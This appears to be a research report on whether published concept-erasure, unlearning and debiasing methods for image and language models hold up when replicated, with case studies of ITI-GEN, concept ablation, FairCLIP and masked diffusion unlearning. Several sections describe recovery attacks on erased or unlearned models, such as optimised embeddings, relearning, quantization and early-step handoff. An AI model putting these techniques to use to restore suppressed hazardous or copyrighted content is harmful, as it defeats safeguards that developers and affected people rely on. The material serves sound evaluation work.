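# How often published fairness and safety mitigations for generative models hold up on replication

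## The methods, their claims and what counts as holding up

Generative models are machine-learning systems that produce new text, images or other media after training on large collections of existing material. Training also leaves in them things that their developers, or the people behind the data, do not want there, such as stereotypes about who does which job, the styles of living artists, nudity, private details and long stretches of copyrighted books. The obvious remedy is to clean the data and train again, but this is expensive and works less well than one might hope. Version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered images. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts,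 and version 2.0 still produced 417.

Many researchers have proposed *mitigations*, which are methods meant to make a trained generative model fairer or safer. *Debiasing* changes a model or its prompts so that outputs depend less on stereotypes, or show groups of people in a chosen proportion. *Concept erasure* changes an image model so that it stops drawing a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. *Unlearning* changes a language model so that it behaves as if it had never learned chosen data or knowledge. The papers that introduce such methods generally report success. Before running any experiment to check such a report, a researcher has to establish what the method does to the model and how much its authors claimed.

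### From prompt to image

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, the developers take an image $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$, at a strength that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks, until almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and a caption $c$, and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ of the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the estimate is close to the true noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the estimated noise, often 50 times. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. A saved set of weights, such as Stable Diffusion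 1.4, is called a *checkpoint*.

A text encoder (CLIP, in Stable Diffusion) turns each word or word piece in the caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. Inside the noise-predicting network, *cross-attention* layers combine these embeddings with the half-finished picture. Each layer multiplies a text embedding $c$ by two weight matrices to get a key, $k=W_kc$, and a value, $v=W_vc$. Each region of the picture has a query $q$. The product of query and key determines how much weight the word gets in that region, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the values. Roughly, a word's key determines where it affects the picture, and its value determines what it contributes there.

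One more ingredient matters for erasure. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)]$$

This is *classifier-free guidance*. With $s=1$, the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues used $s=7.5$ in their image-quality tests, which pushes the image much harder towards the prompt. The bracketed term is useful because it gives the direction in which words such as "Van Gogh" pull the image.

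### Three ways to erase a concept from an image model

*Concept ablation* replaces the unwanted concept with a broader one. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call the broader one the anchor: "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, generic paintings for Van Gogh. They generate about 1,000 anchor images, add noise to them, and fine-tune the network (train it a little further) so that its noise estimate for the target prompt $c$ matches its estimate for the anchor prompt $a$:

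$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\,w_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,a,t)]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\,\|\,\big]$$

Here $w_t$ weights the steps, and "sg" (stop-gradient) holds the anchor's prediction fixed so that training moves the target's prediction toward it. An extra term trains on ordinary anchor images to limit unintended changes to the model. Removing a concept takes about five minutes. The same method also reduced copying of memorised images. For eight prompts that had made the model copy a training image, the average share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

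*Erased Stable Diffusion*, or ESD, needs no anchor and no images, only the concept's name. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues start from a probability: they want a model that produces an image $x$ less often the more the original model would recognise the concept in it,

$$P_\theta(x)\propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns $P(c|x)$ into a ratio of $P(x|c)$ to $P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm, which for a diffusion model corresponds to a noise prediction, gives a target for fine-tuning. Write $\epsilon^*_{\text{name}}$ for the original model's noise estimate when the prompt is the concept's name, and $\epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}$ for its estimate when the prompt is empty. Given the name, the edited model should predict

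$$\epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}-\eta\,[\epsilon^*_{\text{name}}-\epsilon^*_{\text{empty}}]$$

The term in brackets is the same guidance direction as before, now with a minus sign. A frozen copy of the original model computes this target, and 1,000 small training steps bring the edited copy closer to it. With $\eta=1$, the concept's name then moves the image away from the concept by exactly as much as it used to move the image towards it.

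The effect depends heavily on which weights are trained. ESD-x changes only cross-attention, so its effect depends on the words in the prompt, and the authors recommend it for erasing artists' styles. ESD-u changes everything except cross-attention and has a more global effect. This suits erasing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. With ESD-u, the number of images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Across ten object classes, the share of images in which a classifier found the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, but the classifier's accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasure was less effective for churches (73.8% to 54.2%), because the model tended to leave off the crosses but still draw the building.

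*Unified Concept Editing*, or UCE, involves no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat the cross-attention matrices as lookup tables and solve directly for new ones. Given a set $E$ of concepts to edit and a set $P$ to preserve, they look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

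The first sum sends each edited concept to a new output $v_i^*$, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E} v_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{P} c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

To erase an artist, UCE sets $v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}a$, where $a$ is the embedding of a bland word such as "art". The artist's name then gets the same key and value as "art". The edit takes under a minute and leaves the weights outside these matrices unchanged. The second bracket has an inverse only if the two lists contain enough different embeddings to span the whole embedding space, so the formula needs modifying when the lists are short. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version with a third term that guarantees the inverse exists. In the UCE paper's own results, the method can erase 100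 artists with little damage, but at 500 the images no longer match their captions well. The CLIP score, which measures that match, drops from 31.32 for the unedited model to 21.06.

These methods are old for the field but still in use. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE because it fits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. But descriptions of the methods can change from one paper to the next. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues write, presumably by mistake, that ESD-u freezes everything except cross-attention. The ESD paper, which shares authors with theirs, specifies the reverse. Someone who rebuilt ESD-u from their description would train the wrong weights and might then report that the method had failed.

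### Three ways to make a language model unlearn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training raises the probability of the training text $x$ by lowering the loss $-\log p_\theta(x)$. Unlearning methods split the data into a *forget set*, which the model should forget, and a *retain set*, on which its behaviour should stay unchanged.

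*Gradient ascent* changes the model's weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, tested it on models of 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, using passages known to be easy to extract. They also defined when a passage counts as forgotten, which not every paper does. They prompt the model with openings of every possible length from the passage and count how many ten-token runs in its continuations match the real text. They also measure the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right. A passage counts as forgotten when both scores are no higher than the average for text the model has never seen. They report that the larger models lost little or no general ability, except when many passages were forgotten at once, which did substantial damage. Forgetting the passages in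 successive chunks reduced the damage.

The damage has a simple cause. A loss of $-\log p$ has no ceiling, so there is always further to climb. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a small classifier that the push on a passage stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting it. The weights keep moving, and soon the model writes gibberish about everything. The authors call this catastrophic collapse. Their alternative, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), borrows a loss from methods that train models on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse half:

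$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the answer to forget. Let $r$ be the current probability of $y$ given $x$ divided by its probability under $p_{\text{ref}}$. The gradient of the NPO loss is then the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start of training $r=1$, so this factor is 1. With $\beta=1$, the factor falls to about 0.02 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, so further training barely lowers its probability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

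NPO's developers tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Because the biographies are invented, researchers can train a comparison model without the ones that the tested model is meant to forget. The stated goal is for the tested model to match the comparison model after unlearning. NPO-based methods gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods had trouble forgetting even a tenth.

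*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, whose benchmark uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model reads. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

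$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x\in\text{forget}}\|h_\theta(x)-m\,u\|^2+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{x\in\text{retain}}\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the average activation at one chosen layer, $u$ a fixed random direction, $m$ its length and $\gamma$ the weight on the retain set. Text about the dangerous subject thus produces the same meaningless activation whatever it says, while other text produces what it did before. Dang and colleagues derive, under the assumption that the steering succeeds up to a small random error, that the later layers then become unsure of the next token, and the answers come out wrong or nonsensical. They also found a practical limit. When the activations at a layer are naturally longer than $m$, as happens in the middle and late layers, the loss fails to settle and unlearning is weaker.

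Gradient ascent and NPO change the probability of particular answers, and RMU changes the activations that particular texts produce at one layer. None of the three losses measures what the weights still store. The methods may well destroy knowledge too, but this has to be tested.

### Debiasing

Debiasing methods differ mainly in where they intervene. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) group the methods for image models by where they act between the prompt and the finished image.

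The cheapest act on the prompt. A user or a program adds an instruction or a descriptor, so that "doctor" becomes "female doctor" some of the time. In a related approach, researchers train extra tokens or vectors that join the prompt and shift the result; ITI-GEN belongs here. Other methods edit the embedding before the image network receives it. If $b$ is a direction of length 1 that separates, say, the embeddings of male and female terms, then

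$$e'=e-(e\cdot b)\,b$$

strips the component along $b$ from the embedding $e$ of "doctor". This takes away what that one direction encodes. Any trace of gender in other directions survives the projection.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, usually a small added set, using a loss that penalises distance from a desired mix of groups. FairCLIP applies fairness fine-tuning to CLIP, the kind of model that supplies the text encoder. UCE can also debias, using a different target. For a profession $c$ and attributes $g_1,\dots,g_p$, it sets $v^*=W^{\text{old}}[c+\lambda_1g_1+\dots+\lambda_pg_p]$. The program generates images, measures the proportions, adjusts the $\lambda$s and repeats until every group is within five percentage points of its desired share.

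Finally, steering methods read an image model's internal state while it generates a picture and add a correction when it drifts towards a stereotype. This slows generation. In language models, steering typically means adding a vector to the activations at some layer while the model writes.

Unlike erasure claims, debiasing claims require someone to define a fair result. Some authors aim for equal shares, others for the shares in labour statistics, and a method can succeed by one standard and fail by the other. Smith and colleagues distinguish *target fairness*, where authors name an ideal and measure the distance to it, from *threshold fairness*, where they also say how much deviation is acceptable. Target fairness was among the more common types in the literature they surveyed. If a paper reports a smaller gap and calls the model fair without stating an acceptable deviation, a replicator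 can't test the claim of fairness. UCE does specify a five-point band, but uses it as a stopping rule for the algorithm, and the authors don't argue that five points is fair.

### Suppression and removal

The word "erase" can refer to two different claims. A *suppression claim* is that the target no longer appears in outputs under stated prompts. A *removal claim* is that the target is no longer stored in the model. Removal implies suppression, but a model can satisfy the suppression claim and still store everything it did before.

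Kumari and colleagues ablated Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, and prompts with his name then produced ordinary paintings. But when they asked for a "starry night painting" without naming him, the model could still paint it. The method had therefore suppressed Van Gogh's style in response to his name without removing it from the model. They report this example in their limitations section and add that they could also ablate the painting's title once someone had noticed the problem.

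Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with UCE in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which examines whether methods destroy a concept or merely steer around it. They let the unedited model carry out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, then had the edited model finish the image, which was still mostly noise, and Van Gogh's style returned. This is weaker evidence than the result with the painting's title, because the unedited model had already put something of Van Gogh into the starting image. Their averages over ten objects and three styles are stronger evidence. A classifier found the erased concept in 4.4% of the UCE model's images under ordinary prompts, and in 71.2% when they searched for an input embedding that would bring it out. The same search reached only 0.6% on a model edited by gradient ascent, which suggests that the search doesn't supply the concept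 by itself. That comparison is imperfect, because the gradient-ascent model had also become much worse at drawing unrelated things.

Definitions of unlearning have changed as results like these appeared. In *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that early studies counted a concept as unlearned if it was absent from the output when the prompt asked for it. Later work aimed to make any output containing the concept unlikely, whatever the prompt. Feng and colleagues find that there is still no agreed standard. They also doubt that generative models can be judged against a model retrained without the unwanted data, because retraining takes too much computation, two retraining runs produce different models, and the remaining data may be similar enough to teach the model the same thing again.

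Debiasing has a similar gap. Specifying "female doctor" in a prompt changes the image but doesn't change the model's association between doctors and men.

### Three kinds of test

In a *rerun*, independent people repeat the published experiment with the same method, model and kind of data. A *changed-conditions test* checks the same claim with new prompts, new measurements or another checkpoint. In a *recovery test*, testers state their access and effort and try to make a model produce what it was meant to have lost. Access ranges from a text box to the full weights. Testers who have the weights can try *relearning*, which trains the model briefly to see how fast lost knowledge comes back, or *quantization*, which rounds the weights coarsely to store them in fewer bits.

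Failure means something different for each kind of test. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (Colliot, Thibeau-Sutre and Burgos, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility that also apply well here. *Exact* reproducibility means getting identical numbers from the same code, data and random seeds. *Statistical* reproducibility means getting compatible numbers, typically within the original study's margin of error, when chance elements vary. *Conceptual* reproducibility means confirming the finding under different conditions that still fall within the original claim. A rerun checks exact or statistical reproducibility. It can expose a bug, a lucky seed or an overtuned setting, but only if the original paper gave a margin to compare with. Jang and colleagues, for instance, report averages over five random samples of passages without standard deviations, though they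 list the individual runs in an appendix. Changed-conditions tests check conceptual reproducibility as long as they stay within the scope of the original claim. Researchers disagree about where that scope ends, most sharply for recovery tests.

### When is a failed test a failed replication?

Suppose researchers show that their method stops a model from producing images in Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him, but a tester gets such an image by other means. Has the paper failed to replicate?

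Colliot and colleagues give a reason to say no. In their account, a paper's claims and stated limitations together set the scope of a replication. If authors say that their program outlines brain tumours accurately in scans from 3-tesla machines, and that they do not know how it does at 1.5 tesla, then poor results at 1.5 tesla teach us something about how far the method generalises. They do not contradict the paper. Without such a boundary every method fails eventually, since a tester with enough time and computing power can train almost anything into a model. It would also punish candour, as the authors who describe a weakness hand testers the means to fail them. (The chapter is not wholly consistent here. A summary chart files generalisability studies under conceptual reproducibility, while the text places tests outside the claims in a separate category.)

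In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) add the objection that relearning changes the weights through further training, so the tester then examines what is in effect a new model. They prefer to leave the weights alone and vary only the prompt.

The papers' wording and stated purpose support a broader reading of their claims. Authors choose the words "erase", "unlearn" and "forget", which imply more than withholding content on a list of test prompts. They also motivate their work with privacy law, copyright and weapons, where the concern is someone who will go beyond the test prompts. If authors who word their claims vaguely can fall back on the narrowest reading whenever a test goes badly, their claims can never fail. The objection that further training creates a new model also loses its force when developers release the weights,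 because any user can then do that training. It remains a good objection for a model that users can reach only through a text box.

Authors have promised very different things, so neither position holds for the whole field. Kumari and colleagues claim to prevent the model from generating a concept "given its text condition". They acknowledge that a user with the weights can put the concept back, and that an optimised prompt might bring it out. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues say in their abstract that ESD removes concepts permanently, so that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their main experiments do not test this, because they measure images generated from prompts and do not try to restore a concept using the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) nevertheless repeats the claim that erased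 concepts "remain irrecoverable".

This report therefore judges each claim at its published strength and reports wider failures separately. If an ESD model produces Van Gogh's style again after someone retrains its weights, that counts against ESD's claim. The same result from a model ablated with Kumari and colleagues' method is reported separately, because they predicted it.

Some papers make claims of different strengths, and each claim gets its own verdict. In the introduction to the ESD paper, "cannot be circumvented" becomes "cannot be easily circumvented", and the claim in the section on ESD-x covers only erasing Van Gogh's style when his name is in the prompt. If a paper reports experiments on one checkpoint but claims a result for text-to-image diffusion models in general, the claim fails if the result does not hold on another such model.

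| Method | Claim as published | Counts against the claim | Goes in the separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ablation | No target images when the prompt names the target | Target returns under prompts that name it | Target returns by a painting's title or after retraining |
| ESD | Permanent removal, even against users with the weights | Any successful recovery, including relearning | Weak erasure of classes the authors listed as hard, such as churches |
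| UCE, erasing | Styles gone from outputs and "from the model's weights" | Target returns under named prompts; for the wording about weights, any recovery | Damage when erasing far more than 100 artists |
| Gradient ascent | Passages as hard to extract as unseen text | Extraction from a prefix above that level | Return of the text after relearning |
| NPO | Behaviour close to a retrained model on TOFU | Clear differences from the retrained model | Recovery by changing the weights |
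| RMU, as Dang and colleagues frame it | Robustness to attempts at recovering the knowledge | Successful recovery | Damage to abilities outside the retain set |

Under this rule, two edited models that behave identically can receive opposite verdicts because one team wrote a more cautious abstract. The rule is right for judging whether published claims can be trusted, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know whether the concept comes back, whatever the paper claimed. For that decision, the last column is more useful than the verdicts.

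## Rerunning the published experiment

Replicators begin a rerun by listing the paper's claims, each stated so that an experiment could contradict it, and noting which experiment supports each one. "The method makes images fairer" is too vague to check, so they might instead write "With a few dozen reference images per category, the generated images split evenly between the categories," which specifies a procedure and a measurement.

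Next the replicators obtain the code, the weights and the data. Missing weights are a bigger obstacle for unlearning than they look, because the method starts from a model that has already learned the forget set. If the authors don't release that model, the replicators have to train their own and hope it behaves the same.

Before running anything, replicators compare the code with the text. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and code from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports. In 55% of them, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the rest, either the code or the paper omits an important step that the other includes. About half of the mismatches concern the algorithm or the loss function. They also gave papers and code to 22 language models, and the best two found only 46.7% of the real mismatches. *Dude*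 (2026), a later system, extracts claims separately from the paper and the code, then looks for each claim in the other source. Such tools can shorten the search, but with a detection rate below one half, a clean result is weak evidence that the code and paper agree.

Replicators fix the random seed, the number from which a program derives its "random" choices, so that others can repeat their run exactly. They also need to repeat the experiment with several seeds to see how much the results vary. Chance affects unlearning twice, first in training the original model and again in the unlearning itself. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) reports that results from a single training seed can be unrepresentative, and that repeating only the unlearning step does not generally make up for this.

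The safest order is to run the released code unchanged, compare the results with the published numbers, and then correct errors one at a time. This makes it possible to tell whether an error produced the published numbers. A difference from a published number means little if it is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

### ITI-GEN: four claims out of five

ITI-GEN (inclusive text-to-image generation) is a 2023 debiasing method that learns extra prompt tokens from pictures. Its developers designed it for attributes that are hard to specify in words, such as skin tone or the absence of glasses. A prompt for "a person without glasses" makes glasses more likely because it mentions them.

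The user supplies reference images for each category, for example faces with and without glasses. CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings in the same space. Let $\Delta_I$ be the difference between the average image embeddings of the two categories, and $\Delta_P$ the difference between the average embeddings of the prompts that carry the two new tokens. Training adjusts the tokens to lower

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dir}}=1-\langle\Delta_I,\Delta_P\rangle$$

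summed over all pairs of categories. Swapping one token for the other should thus move the prompt in the same direction as swapping one set of pictures for the other. A second loss penalises prompts that stray too far from the original wording. The user then generates equally many images with each token, and the image model itself stays as it was.

Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*, tested five claims using the developers' public code on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that four held: ITI-GEN balances single attributes while preserving image quality; it works for landscapes as well as faces; its tokens carry over to similar prompts and to ControlNet, an add-on that guides an image with a pose or an outline; and it needs only a few dozen reference images and a few minutes of training. Their verdict on carrying over is generous, because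 when they used tokens trained on "a headshot of a person" to generate firefighters and doctors, the pictures stayed diverse but got worse. They call the quality scores for these pictures "slightly higher" (higher is worse), but the scores were 152.94 and 157.6, compared with 54.86 in the main experiment. Part of that gap may come from the number of images, which affects the score.

The claim about balance rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the observed shares are from equal ones. For two categories with shares $p$ and $1-p$ it is

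$$D=\ln 2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This gives 0 for an even split and 0.693 if every image falls into one category. For moustaches, the developers had reported 0.00045. The replicators generated 208 images, 104 with each token, had CLIP classify them and got 0.280577. That value corresponds to a split of 30 to 178: with $p=30/208=0.1442$, the three terms are $0.6931-0.2793-0.1333=0.2806$. (The formula is symmetrical, so the number doesn't reveal whether CLIP saw too many moustaches or too few.)

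They then labelled the same images by hand and got a divergence of 0.000000. A split of 103 to 105 would have given 0.000046, so the labellers must have counted exactly 104 images in each group. CLIP and the human labellers must have disagreed about at least 74 of the 208 images. If the team had relied on CLIP alone, they would have recorded a divergence more than 600 times the published one and wrongly reported a failure.

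Hand labelling did not always improve ITI-GEN's scores, though. The team labelled 14 of the 40 attributes by hand. Compared with CLIP's labels, the hand labels showed a more even split for ten attributes, the same split for two and a less even split for two, including heavy make-up (0.113 by hand, 0.045 by CLIP). The other 26 attributes have only CLIP's figures, some of them poor, such as 0.56 for sideburns. The first claim is therefore well supported for the attributes that people checked and found balanced, but unsettled for many others.

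ITI-GEN's advantage in image quality is also less clear than the automatic score suggests. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. ITI-GEN scored 54.86, while the baseline, which simply writes the category into the prompt, scored 70.55. But human raters who saw images from both methods side by side preferred the baseline in 52.24% of cases. The replicators suspect that the photographs used to calculate the FID resemble ITI-GEN's training images, which would favour ITI-GEN. The human preference is slight, however. The team used 714 images per method, and if each appeared in one comparison, the baseline won 373 of 714. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

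The replicators added a stronger competitor, a baseline called "negative prompting" that needs no training. Classifier-free guidance normally pushes an image away from the prediction for an empty prompt. Negative prompting replaces the empty prompt with the unwanted feature, such as "eyeglasses", so that guidance pushes the image away from that feature. Raters preferred its images to ITI-GEN's in 56.58% of cases, a margin that chance would rarely produce. When CLIP was used to classify the images, negative prompting came closer than ITI-GEN to an even split on 31 of the 40 attributes. It can't replace ITI-GEN for skin tone or other attributes that are hard to name.

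The claim that ITI-GEN can handle many attributes at once did not replicate. For combinations of gender, age and glasses, the developers had reported a divergence of 0.061 for ITI-GEN and 0.399 for the baseline. Gallo Fernández and colleagues found the reverse order, with 0.379 for ITI-GEN and 0.125 for the baseline. They used CLIP here too, but its errors are unlikely to explain the result, because negative prompting scored 0.0005 on the same combinations when measured with CLIP. ITI-GEN's training time also grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

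One cause is the reference images, in which most bald people are men. ITI-GEN's "bald" token produced men and its "not bald" token produced women, and the method failed when asked for bald women. The team tested this explanation with glasses, an attribute that had worked. The token learned gender when they kept only images of men with glasses and women without, but it learned glasses again when they used only men, with and without glasses.

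### Concept ablation: trends on small samples

Concept ablation, which trains an image model to treat a target such as "Van Gogh" like a broader anchor concept such as "painting", also held up when rerun, but the test was much looser. In *Unmasking the Veil*, Garg and Tiwari (2024) used the developers' code and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 200 training prompts and ten evaluation prompts that they had ChatGPT write. After ablation, the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell sharply for both Van Gogh's style and Grumpy Cat. They also confirmed that the main version of the method, which matches the model's own predictions for the anchor, works better than a version that trains on noise added to anchor images, and they studied only the main version further.

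Each score is an average over 25 images, or ten for memorised images, and Garg and Tiwari say they were looking for trends rather than exact values. Samples this small can confirm a large effect but not a specific percentage. The scores for memorised images don't test the original claim, because Kumari and colleagues had counted near-copies of training pictures, and a CLIP score doesn't distinguish a copy from a new picture of the same subject. Garg and Tiwari also skipped a normalisation step that the developers had used for these scores.

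Garg and Tiwari then tried prompts that describe the target without naming it. A description of the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2 did not bring back the target, and neither did the titles of two Van Gogh paintings, although the developers had found that "starry night painting" did. The variant for memorised images did leak, since a vague prompt about volatile cryptocurrency investments still produced the "bitcoin" target. The seriousness of the leak depends on whether the output copied the memorised picture or just showed another bitcoin, but Garg and Tiwari give examples without measuring similarity. The original claim covers only prompts that name the target, so the leak belongs in the separate record and does not count against the paper.

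Their most useful conclusion may be that no CLIP score threshold can distinguish a successful ablation from a failed one. When they modified the method to remove trademarks, the Starbucks logo disappeared from the images, but the score barely changed because the rest of the image still matched the prompt.

### FairCLIP: the objective fell and fairness did not improve

FairCLIP is not a generator. It is a version of CLIP that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024 to recognise glaucoma in eye scans equally well across groups of patients. It matters here for the kinds of error that its rerun exposed, which can occur in any method that fine-tunes a model. The loss is

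$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_{a}d(\mathcal D,\mathcal D_a)$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of scores for matching scans and clinical notes in a batch, $\mathcal D_a$ the same for group $a$, and $d$ the Sinkhorn distance, roughly the effort it takes to reshape one distribution into the other.

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found that the released code computes something else. According to the formula, the score of patient $i$ is $\langle I_i,T_i\rangle$, the match between that patient's scan and note. The code takes the diagonal of $IT^{\top}TI^{\top}$, and written out, its $i$-th entry is

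$$\sum_j\langle I_i,T_j\rangle^2$$

Each patient's score is the sum of the squared match values between that patient's scan and every note in the batch. With 32 patients per batch, 31 of the 32 terms come from other patients' notes, so the same patient's score changes depending on who else is in the batch. The code also divides each group's scores by their sum, a step that isn't in the paper.

A further problem concerns which model the authors kept. Training produces a series of candidate models, and the usual practice is to choose among them on a validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. FairCLIP's code chose on the test set. This inflates results even when nobody intends it. Take ten equally good candidates whose measured scores scatter by one point around the truth: the best-looking one will, on average, appear 1.5 points better than it is. The bias can partly cancel when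 authors choose the baseline in the same way, and Bakker and colleagues did not measure its size. They moved the selection to the validation set and repeated every experiment three times. For race, the comparison with the original looks like this:

| | AUC, ordinary fine-tuning | AUC, FairCLIP | Parity gap, ordinary fine-tuning | Parity gap, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 67.84 ± 0.90 | 70.24 ± 1.26 | 15.35 ± 6.50 | 6.07 ± 2.44 |
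| Bakker and colleagues | 70.14 ± 1.63 | 66.34 ± 1.60 | 8.75 ± 5.72 | 11.77 ± 6.82 |

AUC measures how reliably the model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones (50 is chance), and the parity gap is the difference between groups in how often it predicts disease. FairCLIP improved both in the original paper but worsened both in the rerun. The fall in AUC is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The parity gaps vary so much across the three runs that the rerun doesn't show that FairCLIP made fairness worse, only that the reported gain did not appear. For ethnicity and language, the gap did shrink, though by no more than the variation between runs, while AUC fell by about five and six points. More than 95% of patients belong to a single group on each of these attributes, so a small number of patients determine the result.

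The Sinkhorn distance for Black patients was about 12,182 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31 after FairCLIP, so the training objective worked as intended. The likely reason this did not improve fairness is that the loss evens out how well scans match notes, while the fairness measures depend on which patients the model classifies as ill, and the first need not affect the second. The coding error cannot fully explain the results either. Bakker and colleagues wrote a version that follows the formula, and it roughly equalled ordinary fine-tuning for gender, the attribute on which they had tuned it, but reached an AUC of only 59.54 for race. Tests on a second dataset, of faces, showed no clear gain. Luo and colleagues did not answer emails from Bakker and colleagues.

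### Masked diffusion unlearning: files that did not suffice

Most language models generate text from left to right, but masked diffusion models start with a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, in no fixed order. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU), which trains the model to answer a question from the forget set as the original model would if the question were masked. The paper reports that MDU balanced forgetting and retaining better than existing methods on two benchmarks, TOFU, which covers invented authors, and RWKU, which covers real celebrities. The experiments used two models, LLaDA and Dream.

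Garber and Tirer reported in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (October 2026) that they could not reproduce those numbers from the released files. They propose a rival method, so they benefit if MDU does badly, but most of their findings concern public files that anyone can inspect.

The release included neither the models trained on TOFU nor the models after unlearning. The paper gives settings for training on TOFU, but no learning rate or number of steps for unlearning. Rebuilding the TOFU-trained model takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues trained LLaDA for 1,000 passes over TOFU. With 4,000 questions and 16 per step, that is 250,000 steps. Garber and Tirer then ran their own unlearning method for 250 steps.

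The training script also used the wrong retain set by default. TOFU has one file of training examples about the authors whom the model should remember, and another with paraphrased and altered answers, used only to score the model on those authors. MDU's configuration pointed to the scoring file. A model trained on that file has been trained on test data, so its retention score may reflect this training instead of knowledge that survived the unlearning. Garber and Tirer switched to the training file but do not establish which file produced the published numbers. An automated comparison of code and paper could easily miss such an error, since Baumgärtner and Gurevych, for instance, do not count a wrong default setting as a mismatch if users can override it.

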